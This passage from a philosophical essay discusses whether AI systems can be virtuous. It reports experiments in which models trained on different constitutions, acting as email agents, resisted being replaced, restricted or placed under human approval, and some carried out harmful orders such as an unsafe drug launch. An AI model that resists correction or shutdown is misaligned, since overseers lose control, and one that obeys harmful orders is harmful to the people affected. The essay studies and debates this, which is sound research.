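| Lie, and secure enormous honesty later | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent will give up a little honesty now for a lot more later, but it won't tell the lie, because the future can never add more than 3, however much honesty the lie would bring about.

This procedure doesn't require a human body or childhood. Grietzer calls such practices natural partly because they are stable and both humans and AI systems could learn them easily. They are stable if success reinforces them, as when a kind act makes other people kinder and creates more chances to be kind. Grietzer supports this empirical claim with examples from mathematics and friendship, not with experiments on AI, and also admits that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves.

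A system could also excel at one practice while harming everyone outside it. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that looks after one couple and harvests the Earth for computing power to do it better. The proposed remedy is that general virtues such as kindness and respect should govern every specialised practice. But a system can't be kind to humans without knowing what harms them, so even an AI with virtues of its own would need an account of the human good.

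Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, doubt that machines can be fully virtuous. Aristotle distinguished good habits from practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation requires. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI system could reach "nice teenager level", responding decently in routine cases. They think it could go no further, because no rule or training set covers every situation and a machine could only weigh kindness against honesty arbitrarily. They cite Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot that followed 19 rules but could not settle conflicts between them. This is a good argument against reducing virtue to a list of rules, but it is weaker against systems that learn judgement from examples, because people also learn it from limited examples and can't state the rule they follow.

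### Training AI systems to be virtuous or subordinate

Some developers already aim to make their AI systems virtuous. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) quote this passage in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* and test what training an AI to be virtuous might do.

They used constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles, and developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. They wrote three constitutions. The Virtuous one, based on the *Nicomachean Ethics*, directs the system to judge instructions rather than simply obey them, and makes the system's own rational flourishing its ultimate good. The Subordinate one, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, makes service to humanity the ultimate good. The Generic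 one calls for helpful and harmless answers without adopting a particular ethical theory.

In one experiment, researchers took Mistral-7B, a small model already given Generic training, and trained it on 1,000 more examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half answers revised under one of the constitutions. They then asked whether it would endorse 779 statements on topics such as power, wealth and human oversight, and counted the answers that would be worrying if they came from a far more capable system. The share of these risky answers started at 32.3 per cent. It rose to 52.9 per cent with Virtuous examples and 36.6 per cent with more Generic ones, and fell to 14.6 per cent with Subordinate ones.

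The measured effect of Virtuous training depends on how one classifies the answers. With a second method, the share was 45.8 per cent before training, 54.8 per cent after Virtuous training and 51.1 per cent after Generic training, a small difference. Both methods showed a large fall after Subordinate training. But that training also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those involving cybercrime and misinformation. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.8 to 21.7 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent after Virtuous training.

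Del Pinal and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, as an email agent in fictional organisations. In some scenarios, the organisation planned to replace the agent, restrict its tools or require human approval for its actions. In others, an employer ordered something that the company's expert had called unlawful or unsafe, such as launching a drug that might seriously harm about 3 per cent of patients. One version of the agent had a one-sentence constitution with the instruction to be virtuous. Another was trained to be helpful and had no constitution.

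| Training | Acted against a decision about itself | Carried out a harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| Told only to be virtuous | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| Subordinate | 29.3% | 63.0% |
| Helpfulness only | 54.3% | 17.5% |

The most convincing result is that subordination is dangerous. Aristotle's natural slave is a poor model for a safe machine because, as Del Pinal and colleagues point out, a system that defers to people in authority will also defer to bad people in authority.

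The evidence that virtue is dangerous is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Agents with no constitution resisted decisions about themselves slightly more often than Virtuous ones, so virtue did not create the resistance in this test, although Virtuous agents held out longer than the others when someone argued with them over several turns. In four of the five scenario categories, an objection alone counted as acting against the decision. But an employee who asks a manager to reconsider is behaving very differently from one who resorts to blackmail, and may be behaving well. The Virtuous agents were not reliably good either. They authorised the drug launch in 48.3 per cent of trials, and one reasoned that "my role is to execute the plan".

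The Virtuous constitution also treats helping humans as commendable insofar as it exercises the system's own virtues, so human well-being is secondary from the start. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect there is little middle ground between this and servility, because a flourishing agent must be able to demand reasons when others interfere with it. But a good surgeon accepts inspections, partly because she knows she may have faults she can't see. MacIntyre thought dependent creatures need virtues for receiving help. Accepting correction could be a similar virtue in a system whose values nobody can yet verify, and a constitution that included this virtue would be worth testing.

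### An AI that could change human nature

A doctor can't make a patient healthy by changing what health is for human beings, but a powerful AI system might be able to do something like this. Suppose its target is meeting human needs, and many people are lonely. It could help them make friends, or it could use genetics and upbringing to produce, over several generations, humans who don't need friends. By the standard of their own life form, these people would lack nothing by being friendless, just as a cactus lacks nothing by having shallow roots.

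C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, worried about such power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought all cultures had recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. Teachers who accept the Tao pass on a standard that binds them too, as old birds teach young birds to fly. Lewis feared a generation of "conditioners" who no longer believed in the Tao and could give their descendants whatever values they liked. They would treat later generations as a poultry-keeper treats his birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about. Humanity's power over its own nature would then be the power of a few people over everyone who came after them.

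Carlsmith takes this seriously because he thinks advanced AI could put some people now alive in a similar position. But he argues that Lewis gives no good reason to believe in the Tao. Even if rule without objective values had to be tyranny, that would not show that objective values exist.

Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confuses changing a person with creating one. Suppose Alice cares only about making paperclips, while Bob loves joy and beauty. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she resembled Bob would be a terrible violation, but creating Bob instead of Alice violates nobody, and Bob is as free as anyone else to act on what he loves. Carlsmith admits that developers can't always rely on this distinction, since training repeatedly alters a system that already exists. Young children are also a difficult case, because they don't yet have settled values for a parent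 or an AI tutor to respect. Carlsmith has no complete theory of acceptable influence, but he thinks that consent, understanding and the freedom to walk away matter, as does the difference between offering someone an argument and rewiring their brain.

The plan to breed people who don't need friends might pass these tests, because it could work entirely by changing who is born, and the people it produced might be glad to exist. Carlsmith agrees that creating people can still be tyrannical, for example if a dictator filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. On the human-nature reading, we can also object by judging a proposed change against the nature humans have now. By that standard, losing the capacity for friendship would be a great loss, but losing the tendency to develop dementia would not.

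Lewis would ask why the present standard should have any authority once people can rewrite it. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge", he wrote. Carlsmith replies that it can be both. If someone offered to make us love cruelty instead of joy, we could refuse because we love joy. That would not be confused, since we have only our present values to judge from.

This is a good answer to a single large change, but human nature could also change in small steps. Congdon thinks people already change their life form by finding new words for their needs, and they have usually argued about the words. An AI system that advised everyone could encourage many slight changes that nobody noticed or debated. Each generation might find the next change acceptable by its own standard, yet later generations could end up living in ways the first would have thought barely human. The student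 who moved between unranked options lost out in a similar way. To prevent this, the system would have to compare every proposed change with human nature as it was at the start. But that would bind later generations to a standard that earlier ones had fixed, which is very close to what Lewis feared.
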